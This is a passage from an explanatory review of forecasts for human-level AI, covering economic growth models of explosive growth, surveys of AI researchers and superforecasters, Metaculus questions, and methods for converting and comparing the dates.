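The last column describes a world where customers insist that humans still provide a fifth of what labour used to contribute. Growth is a third lower than with full replacement, but wages rise with the economy instead of collapsing. The model is therefore a much better guide to growth than to wages, because wages depend on a preference for human service that nobody has measured for such a world.

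Almost all the acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. Growth after the switch would be 25% a year if the price halved every four years, close to what the superforecasters of 2022 expected, but only 4.3% if the price didn't fall. Hanson chose cautious values, assuming in particular that doubling all the workers, factories and computers would less than double output. In a version where technology also improves with experience, moving 4% of labour's weight to machines shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more makes growth accelerate without limit.

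The switch could also be gradual. In a second version, people keep the jobs where their advantage is largest, and machines take over the rest one by one. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in a job harder than 75% of jobs as in one harder than 25%. With computer prices halving every two years and output per person growing by 22% a year, machines would go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years.

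Hanson knew that readers would find growth of 45% absurd. In reply, he cited an early version of his work on growth modes, whose median prediction was that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He considered the date very uncertain, but it has passed without such a shift.

### Growth above 30% a year

Later work examines whether the acceleration still occurs under more realistic assumptions. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Davidson explains past acceleration with a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth has been roughly steady since.

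AI that can do people's work would restore the feedback loop, because companies could spend extra output on more AI workers, which would produce more ideas. Davidson finds that many standard growth models then predict explosive growth, even when each new idea is harder to find than the last.

The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for the loop by comparing five regions that were cut off from each other 10,000 years ago, from Eurasia to Flinders Island off Tasmania. Their ranking by level of technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by original population, which would happen by chance once in 120 tries. But Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate, and five regions are too few to separate the two explanations.

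Davidson thinks the arguments justify a probability above 10% for explosive growth by 2100, and his own estimate is about 30%. He finds the early dates from historical curves less convincing. Roodman's model gives a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, but such curves typically imply that the economy should already be growing by about 7% a year. When Davidson makes the curve match recent growth, explosive growth starts about forty years later.

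Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that growth could exceed 30% even without new ideas or cheaper computers. In their simplest model this happens if:

Cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. If an AI worker needs Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the estimated cost is about $15,000, and the economy has to save 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country. At 10^16 FLOP/s the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to save all of its output. If prices halve every two and a half years, the cost would fall from $150,000 to $15,000 in about eight years. The cost of running a copy therefore matters as much for dating the transition as it does for mass production.

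Their result differs from Hanson's because they assume that doubling workers and factories doubles output. With Hanson's values after the switch, doubling every input raises output by only 70%. Which assumption is right is one of the main questions in the debate, and evidence from today's economies can't settle it because no economy has been able to build workers the way it builds factories.

### Tasks that resist automation

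The strongest economic objection is that the tasks AI can't do would hold back the whole economy, as they hold back research in Davidson's later model. Davidson thinks this may be why a century of automation hasn't raised growth. As farming became more productive, it shrank as a share of the economy, and sectors where productivity rose more slowly came to determine overall growth.

Hanson made a similar argument in his 1998 essay, where he doubted that any single technology could speed up the whole economy. He wrote that even free electricity would help less than people expect, because most of the price of electricity pays for delivery. By 2008 he had made an exception for machines that replace workers. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so such machines would relieve a shortage that affects every sector.

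Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far the remaining tasks would hold output back. If a fraction f of tasks stays with people, and the others become almost free, output rises by a factor of:

f^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

The value of ρ is negative, and lower values mean that tasks are harder to substitute for one another. Estimates of how well capital replaces labour in the United States suggest values between −1.2 and −0.14. The last column of the table below shows the longest the transition could take with growth still averaging 30% a year.

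| Share of tasks that stay human | ρ | Increase in output | Longest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1 | 400 times | 23 years |
| 10% | −1 | 100 times | 18 years |
| 25% | −1 | 16 times | 11 years |
| 10% | −2 | 32 times | 13 years |
| 25% | −2 | 8 times | 8 years |

Davidson later guessed that firms would need about ten years to hand over most cognitive work to AI. On that schedule, every row except the last still has explosive growth. The objection therefore holds only if humans keep a large share of tasks and bottlenecks are strong, or if the rollout is much slower.

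The table overstates AI's potential effect on output in one way, because it assumes unlimited machine labour on the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. If AI only ever supplies nine times as much labour as people do, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. The working standard for mass production is a million cheap copies, which would be far too few to transform an economy with billions of workers unless they did research that made AI much cheaper or better.

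### Regulation, land and energy

Governments could also prevent rapid growth by restricting the training or use of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to work for several decades, because any country that held back would give up enormous wealth and military power. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed but not stopped. They also point to England, which from the 1780s banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers defeated the bans, and by the 1840s England had given them up.

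The comparison is weaker for the next ten or twenty years. A spinning machine was much easier to copy than an advanced chip factory is. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that governments could enforce limits on training runs above about 10^27 FLOP for some time, but they argue that better algorithms would eventually make such limits very hard to maintain.

Physical limits look less serious at first. People have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. Even with no gain in efficiency, output could grow roughly a hundredfold before land ran short, which would take almost eighteen years at 30% growth a year.

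Limits on how fast people can build are a harder problem. China's economy grew about 10% a year during its decades of catching up, and explosive growth would require three times that rate worldwide. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI would help with construction, and that investment delays would prevent explosive growth only if factories and equipment expanded much more slowly than the rest of the economy. Based on past accelerations alone, they estimate a 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth becomes ten times faster. They lower this estimate because current evidence on returns to scale is favourable.

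They consider nine objections and rate five as unlikely to prevent explosive growth and four as very unlikely to. They still conclude that explosive growth is only about as likely as not this century, assuming that human-level AI arrives. These judgements are consistent because, if each of the five had an independent 15% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance that none of them would is 44%. The objections overlap, which raises that number, but the calculation shows why answering them one at a time can't justify confidence in explosive growth.

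### Early signs

World output still grows by only a few per cent a year, and recent productivity research shows no sign of a jump. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. Growth of 2% a year would then fall to 1% by the time productivity had doubled. Roodman points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published by Coefficient Giving, that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so a slow trend doesn't rule out a jump. But AI would have to reverse the trend, since other technology isn't speeding growth up.

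If Hanson is right about growth modes, official growth figures would give almost no warning of the transition. In his illustration, the growth rate is less than 0.4% above normal in one year and 6% above normal in the next. An economy that usually grows by 3% a year would grow by 3.01% and then 3.18%, and neither year would be distinguishable from an ordinary one. He suggests looking for a small part of the economy that already grows at roughly the new mode's rate.

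AI hardware is an obvious candidate, but Shiller thinks the world spent only about $100 billion on it in 2025, little more than a thousandth of world output. If that spending doubled every year, it would take nine and a half years to match the whole economy of 2019. Hanson notes that nearly every fast-growing sector slows down long before it gets that large.

In his machine-intelligence model, the share of income that goes to computers would rise from about 2% towards 27% or more as the transition approached. Wages are a poor guide because they keep rising until machines can do most jobs. The economist William Nordhaus used this kind of evidence in seven tests on American data up to 2014, including wages, productivity and capital's share of income. Five showed no movement towards explosive growth, and the other two suggested it might come around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against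 explosive growth before 2040, but not against it later in the century. The data also predate the language models that are now the main evidence for early human-level AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect most of the growth to come late, because the last tasks to be automated limit total output until then. Suppose AI takes over 1% of today's tasks each year and ρ is −1. Their formula gives growth of 2% in the first year and about 4% halfway through. Growth reaches 23% when a tenth of the tasks are left and passes 30% two years later. On that path, the share of tasks that firms have handed to AI would show the transition's progress decades earlier than GDP would.

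## Asking experts and forecasters

A forecaster can ask people for a date instead of building a model. Most surveys go to AI researchers, who know the technology, or to superforecasters, who have good records at predicting other things. They can consider things that no model includes, such as a promising idea that a laboratory hasn't published. But few of them show a calculation, so readers usually can't correct one input and work out a new date, the way Crox did with Davidson's model.

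### From answers to a date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues turned opinions into a date as follows:

1. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 in a leading AI journal or at one of five conferences, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them.
2. They described the topic only vaguely in the invitation, so that strong views about AI would have less influence on who took part. They offered $50, because a trial had shown that payment brought in more replies. In all, 2,778 people responded, or 15%.
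3. They asked about half of the respondents for the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the rest how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years.
4. They averaged the curves fitted to each person's answers and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

The combined result was 2047, but the two ways of asking gave very different dates. The average curve reached 50% probability in 2040 (after 17 years) among people who chose the years themselves, and in 2057 (after 34 years) among those who received fixed years and chose the probabilities. Earlier rounds had shown the same effect. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. Mentioning a date 40 years away may make distant dates seem more reasonable, though that is only a guess.

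The forecast date also depends on how the answers are averaged. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI an even chance within 10 years and another gives it an even chance within 50, and each thinks its chance of arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, stays constant. The average of their two dates is 30 years away. The average of their probability curves reaches 50% after about 20 years, when the first researcher's probability is about 75% and the second's is about 25%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both take judgement. Two analysts could therefore get different dates from the same answers.

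### Four surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports an earlier survey in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts got a later date from the 352 researchers who answered the first survey in its own series, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

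The latest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

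| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that all occupations can be automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys. AI Impacts also invited researchers from four more venues in 2023, but this probably didn't cause the change, because researchers from the two original venues gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

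Respondents changed their minds much less about particular tasks. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 of them moving later. The contrast suggests that researchers were reacting to a general impression of faster progress rather than adding up the time needed for the remaining steps, although distant dates also have more room to move than near ones.

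The 2024 answers are already old. The researchers responded two months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, and the longest time horizon that METR measured rose about twelvefold in the year after that release.

### Every task or every occupation

A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates in each survey should be close together. Price can't explain the gap, because both definitions require machines to do the work "better and more cheaply" than people. That condition also means the researchers were estimating when machines would undercut human wages, rather than when the first human-level system would work.

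Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the difference either. They note that only the HLMI question included the assumption of no major disruption to science, and some respondents may have left physical work out of "tasks". Some may also have given the date when employers would actually replace people, although both questions were only about what would be feasible.

The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date.

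This could make the later date more reliable, since it comes from people who considered specific obstacles, but the obstacles they chose were not very convincing. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. AI researchers evidently expected work like their own to be among the last to be automated, yet AI companies now use AI more for programming than for almost anything else.

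The gap between the two forecasts is also much smaller at the early end of the curve. In 2023, the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. Most of the 69-year difference comes from their forecasts for the distant future, which are the least stable. The date for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap between 2042 and 2098 doesn't come from asking different kinds of researchers. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the researchers' forecast should also mention 2098, or explain why the question about tasks is better.

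### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year monthly survey of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Because many of them answer more than once, the institute can tell whether people have changed their minds, which is hard to do with a new sample each time.

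The panel answered questions about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
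- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance and, on the same assumption, expected it in 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. Multiplying the medians gives rough overall probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, so quoting 2050 as the experts' median makes their forecast sound about seven years earlier than it is.

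FRI's cost condition for AGI is looser than the one for HLMI. If a professional earns $50 an hour, a system that costs $250 an hour would count as AGI but would be five times too expensive to pass the cost test for mass production. If its price fell 13-fold a year, as prices for a given benchmark score recently have, it would pass within eight months. FRI also leaves out physical work, which makes its AGI easier to achieve than HLMI, but it sets a high standard for everything else.

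The panelists were also predicting one another's opinions. This gives the Forecasting Research Institute a clear way to settle the question, but the answers combine a forecast about machines with a forecast about when colleagues will be willing to call something AGI. Readers of the institute's post *Introducing LEAP* argued over an earlier question of this type, and the institute revised both the post and its report.

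An earlier report on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that about half of the variation across all its questions came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Finding out which experts are right would therefore remove only part of the uncertainty, because even those experts aren't sure.

### How wording changed the tournament's answers

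FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also supplied the forecasts of computing inputs compared with Cotra's, asked about advanced AI in several ways. Its 169 forecasters worked in teams for four months in 2022, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. Many of them then answered a follow-up survey on their own, without prizes, between November 2022 and February 2023. The table shows median answers from Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

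| Event | When asked | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI" exists | Tournament | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists | Tournament | 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 | 46% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or has an equally large effect | Follow-up | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | Follow-up | 3.8% by 2070, 3% by 2100 | 16% by 2070, 10% by 2100 |

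The superforecasters gave "advanced AI" an even chance by 2060, but gave AI that could replace human labour only a 13% chance by 2070. These forecasts may be consistent, because they are about different events. To count as advanced AI, one system had to pass for human during two hours of hostile questioning, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn an old Atari game from no more than 100 hours of play. A system could do all that and still be a poor employee, or be too expensive to replace anyone, since the criteria don't include price.

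Other answers are harder to reconcile. Both groups gave rapid economic growth a lower chance by 2100 than by 2070, even though anything that happens by 2070 will also have happened by 2100. About 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, or by 2072. These people were experienced at working with probabilities, so the inconsistencies suggest they didn't have one settled view on each question.

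The timing of the follow-up doesn't explain why the forecasts became more cautious. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, early in the follow-up period, which should have made the later answers more optimistic about AI, if anything. Discussion during the tournament didn't produce agreement. The spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, but the spread among AI experts grew by 35%.

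FRI's 2026 figures imply that superforecasters now give AGI about a 40% chance by 2047, whereas those in the follow-up survey gave it 13% by 2070. Part of the increase comes from the easier 2026 definition, which leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast, revise it at any time, and see the combined result. It has two well-known questions about general AI, one with a fairly easy set of tests and one with a harder set. The tournament's tests for advanced AI were between these two sets in difficulty.

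| Metaculus question | Median on October 31, 2022 | Median on July 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 2028 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | 2040 | October 2032 |

The earlier dates come from Hadshar and the later ones from Metaculus's list of questions on AGI (July 2026), with 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters per question. The date for the strong question moved up by about eight years in less than four years. The date for the weak question has stayed in 2028, as it should if progress has been about as fast as the forecasters expected.

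The superforecasters' date of 2060 for an event of intermediate difficulty was twenty years later than even the strong Metaculus date. Some tournament teams argued that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Its users choose which questions to answer, and those who choose questions about AI may well already expect a lot from it. Still, the strong date has since moved even earlier, so the users now think their previous forecast was too late.

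Forecasters with good records still disagree. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by that year. Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass a hostile Turing test against a highly capable person with expert help, a definition that again leaves out cost.

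### Who answers

People's expectations of AI vary greatly with where they work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff at Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers expect that of their own jobs.

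Anthropic's staff may know more, because they work closely with advanced models. They also report much larger time savings than other people who use AI at work. But anyone who thought AI was overrated would be less likely to join the company, and employees have reasons to believe their work matters. A survey can't separate what they have learned from the beliefs that led them to apply.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the companies building the most advanced models.

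AI Impacts finds researchers to survey through the venues where they publish, and AI companies now publish less at those venues. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented. Including more of them would probably make the forecast date earlier.

A smaller bias points the same way. In 2023, people who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that they were only 84% as likely as the average person to reply. Researchers who worry about AI's dangers are probably keener to take part, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. AI Impacts thinks there are too few of them to matter much, since only about 10% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the effects of machines smarter than people.

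Some researchers decline to take surveys because they dislike the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, looked through the 2023 survey and declined to answer it because, he says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. AI Impacts replies that few people drop out after starting, and that people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same median risk of extinction as everyone else. That is a good answer on extinction, but it doesn't show whether the people who declined would have given later dates for HLMI.

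Small polls need even more care. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% think AGI already exists and another 44% expect it within five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, with no condition about cost. Yet 52% also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe this while also believing that AGI already exists or will within five years.

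### The record on near-term questions

Nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, because it hasn't happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as the most important limitation of expert surveys. We can only check how well the same kinds of people predicted nearer-term events, and in several prominent cases they expected slower progress than occurred.

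In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

AI time horizons also nearly reached the FRI panel's year-end forecasts while its spring 2026 survey was still open. The survey asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

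The panel seems to have expected a return to roughly the average pace since 2019, even though the recent doubling time was closer to four months. Its forecast for eight-hour tasks looks even more cautious. The median expert gave 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months after the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

AI may also have surprised the experts in mathematics. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 holds up, this happened about a year after the forecast. Spreading the 60% evenly over the fifteen years would have given the first year only a 4% chance, though the early result doesn't by itself make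 the forecast wrong.

These examples come from mathematics and software, where AI has improved fastest, so they probably overstate how much experts underestimate progress in general. Forecasters can also overestimate progress. Events so far have moved at 65% to 90% of the pace in the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2027.

The HLMI date has moved earlier in every AI Impacts survey since the first, which is another reason to suspect that the researchers' dates are too late. People who use new evidence well should be as likely to move a forecast later as earlier, because they have already allowed for any change they can predict. Three revisions can't prove that the researchers react too little to new evidence, especially as the first moved the date by only one year, but they do suggest treating 2042 as a late estimate for HLMI.

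Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI uses Lifland and Erdil to illustrate why near-term scores may not settle longer-term disagreements. Lifland expected AGI around 2031 and Erdil has argued for a wait of several decades, but people with such different dates can still make similar predictions about next year's benchmarks. They may disagree about how much those benchmark gains will change the rest of the economy.

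## Comparing the forecasts on equal terms

Published dates for human-level AI run from the late 2020s to the middle of the next century. Part of that spread is real disagreement about AI. The rest arises because forecasters answered different questions in different years, and a reader can remove most of it by converting each forecast before comparing it:

1. Name the event. Write down what the system has to do, whether that includes physical work, and what it may cost.
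2. Note when the forecaster made the forecast, and allow for the years that have since passed without the event.
3. If the date assumes that the event happens at all, bring in the chance that it doesn't.
4. Decide whether the date is for a system that works, one that somebody could afford, or one that firms actually use.
5. If the forecast stops at the first system, add the time until a million copies could work for human wages.

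Stating which event each forecast predicts matters even when the same person made both. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. In his 2023 work, published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson uses the same term but mostly ignores running costs because he expects them to be low.

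The second step can move a date by years. In October 2022, according to Epoch AI's review of forecasts, Metaculus users gave AGI a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2039 and 63% by 2050. That curve implies about a 15% chance by the end of 2026. Someone who accepted the curve and then learned only that AGI hadn't arrived by then would have to spread that 15% over later years. This would move the median to about 2045, where the old curve reaches 57.5%. The Metaculus median has instead moved to October 2032, so the effect of other news about AI far outweighed this correction. For Cotra's 2020 model, which gave little probability to the early years, the same correction is only a year or two.

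Recent price trends suggest that the last step adds one to four years if the first system costs around $1,000 an hour, and no time if it is cheap and plentiful from the start. Davidson's figure of ten years for firms to hand over their work to AI should be added only if the question is about use.

### From a conditional date to an overall one

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and, on that condition, a median date of 2050. To get the overall median of about 2057 from these answers, start with the overall probability:

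Chance by year t = P × F(t)

- P is the chance that the event happens before 2100, here 0.8.
- F(t) is the chance that it has happened by year t, assuming that it happens before 2100.

The overall median is the year in which this product reaches 50%, so F(t) has to be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The panel's conditional curve reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. A straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in 2057. If P were below 50%, there would be no median date this century.

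This conversion is only approximate for a panel, because the institute took the median of each answer separately, and the panelist with the median P may not be the one with the median date. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 95%, an 80% and a 60% chance, and their conditional medians are 2040, 2050 and 2060, not necessarily in that order. The published medians are 80% and 2050 however the answers pair up. But if each person's curve rises as steeply as the panel's, the median overall date can range from 2052 to 2067, depending on the pairing. Anyone with the individual answers can avoid the problem by converting each person's forecast before taking the median.

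Asking panelists what their colleagues will agree on may encourage honest answers. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* points out that researchers sometimes ask about other people's views for this reason.

### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the forecasts from the earliest date to the latest, with those that give only a probability at the end.

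| Forecast | Event | Method | Made | Date or probability | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Task lengths and a model of AI research | April 2026 | 50% by about mid-2029 | First system |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | Website users' forecasts | July 2026 | 50% by October 2032 | First system |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Same as Kokotajlo | Same as Kokotajlo | April 2026 | 50% by about mid-2033 | First system |
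| Cotra, own view | Transformative AI | Anchors, adjusted by judgement | 2022 | 50% by 2040 | First system |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Survey of researchers | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 | First system, at a competitive cost |
| Davidson, takeoff model | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Computation and economic growth | 2023 | 50% by 2043 | Both |
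| Cotra, model | A project could afford to train transformative AI | Biological anchors | 2020 | 50% by 2052 | First system |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI at up to five times human cost | Expert panel | Spring 2026 | 50% by about 2057 | First system |
| Hanson, growth modes | The economy enters a faster mode of growth | Past economic growth | 1998 to 2000 | Middle estimate about 2066 | Mass production |
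| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could do every job better and more cheaply | Survey of researchers | December 2024 | 50% by 2098 | First system, at a competitive cost |
| Hanson, own view | Human-level AI | Long-run trends and judgement | 2020s | 50% by about 2150 | First system |
| Davidson, base rates | AGI at human cost or less | Past effort without success | 2021 | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 | First system, at human cost |
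| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for under $25 an hour | Ten conditional steps | 2023 | 0.4% by 2043 | Both |

Adding up to four years to the forecasts that cover only the first system hardly changes the order, because most of the gaps between forecasts are much larger. Comparing probabilities for a single year is more informative. Linear interpolation between the published points gives a chance by 2043 of about 32% in Cotra's 2020 model and 27% among the institute's experts. Davidson's base rates give about 10%.

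### Where the differences come from

In the models based on computation, changing either the assumed requirement or the rate of progress can move the date by about ten years. Lowering the requirement did this in Davidson's model, and correcting the growth rates did it in Cotra's. Changing several inputs at once has a much larger effect. According to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, the three preset scenarios in Davidson's online tool give full automation in 2027, in 2040 and never.

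Feedback from automation makes a difference of about six years in Davidson's best guess. How strong that feedback appears in practice depends on which company figure one uses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research work, and that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's work that AI completes with only high-level supervision was much lower, at 26% in August. It adds that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

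Davidson's formula implies that research would be at least ten times faster if AI had fully taken over 90% of the work, and at least 1.35 times faster if it had fully taken over 26%. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, which is far closer to the lower figure, so a forecaster should use the supervised share as a model's input rather than the share that AI has a hand in.

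Bottlenecks mostly affect the gap between forecast dates for AI and forecast dates for its economic effects. In the growth model behind Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if equipment and technology stay the same. Going from 100 billion AI workers to a trillion might therefore fall far short of doubling output. Someone could accept Davidson's date for AI and still expect Hanson's next growth mode to begin decades later.

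Differing definitions cause the largest gap in the table that is unrelated to technology. AI Impacts asked the same population of researchers about tasks and about occupations, and got dates 56 years apart.

Even after these conversions, people who know the same models and roughly agree on the event can give very different dates. In a 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 2027, 2036 and 2073 for transformative AI. Much of the remaining difference comes from how far people trust a detailed model when its conclusion has little historical precedent.

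### Starting from base rates

Davidson's 2021 method starts from the history of AI research. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and has since heard only how much effort goes into it each year and that nobody has built AGI. He then asks what chance this person should give AGI by 2036.

He treats each year of research as a trial that could have produced AGI. The simplest approach is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance for the next year was 1 in 66, and the chance over the sixteen years to 2036 was about 20%. But the same rule would have given AGI an absurdly high 50% chance in the first year of research.

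Davidson therefore chooses a much smaller chance for the first year. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures lower that chance, the probability of AGI within the next m years is:

m ÷ (X + n + m − 1)

- X sets the first year's chance, which is 1 in X.
- n is the number of years that have already failed.

With X at 300, his central value, the chance by 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or 4%. It is about 9% with X at 100 and between 1% and 2% with X at 1,000. Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule again.

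The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. The central estimate for 2036 rises to 8% if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in all the research done so far, and to 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computation used for AI. Both quantities were growing quickly, so each calendar year contains more trials. Davidson combines the three versions, gives 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and gets an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other settings he finds plausible give between 1% and 18% by 2036.

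Past failures to build AGI affect the forecast surprisingly little. With X at 300, six more years without AGI after 2020 lower the next year's chance only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The forecast depends almost entirely on X, which Davidson chooses by considering broad classes of technology, such as ambitious but feasible ones that a serious scientific field is trying to build.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method useless because there was no clear first trial and no sensible probability to assign to one. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to describe uncertainty about how much effort AGI needs, and that a different mathematical form would give similar results. This addresses the objection about trials but doesn't make the probability of 1 in 300 easier to defend.

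The method deliberately leaves out what AI can do, so it would produce the same probability whether or not language models had ever worked. Davidson presents the result as a starting point that other evidence should change, so his 2021 figure of 8% by 2036 doesn't contradict the median of 2043 he gave two years later. In 2026 there is a great deal of other evidence, and someone who still gives 8% by 2036 has to argue that almost none of it matters.

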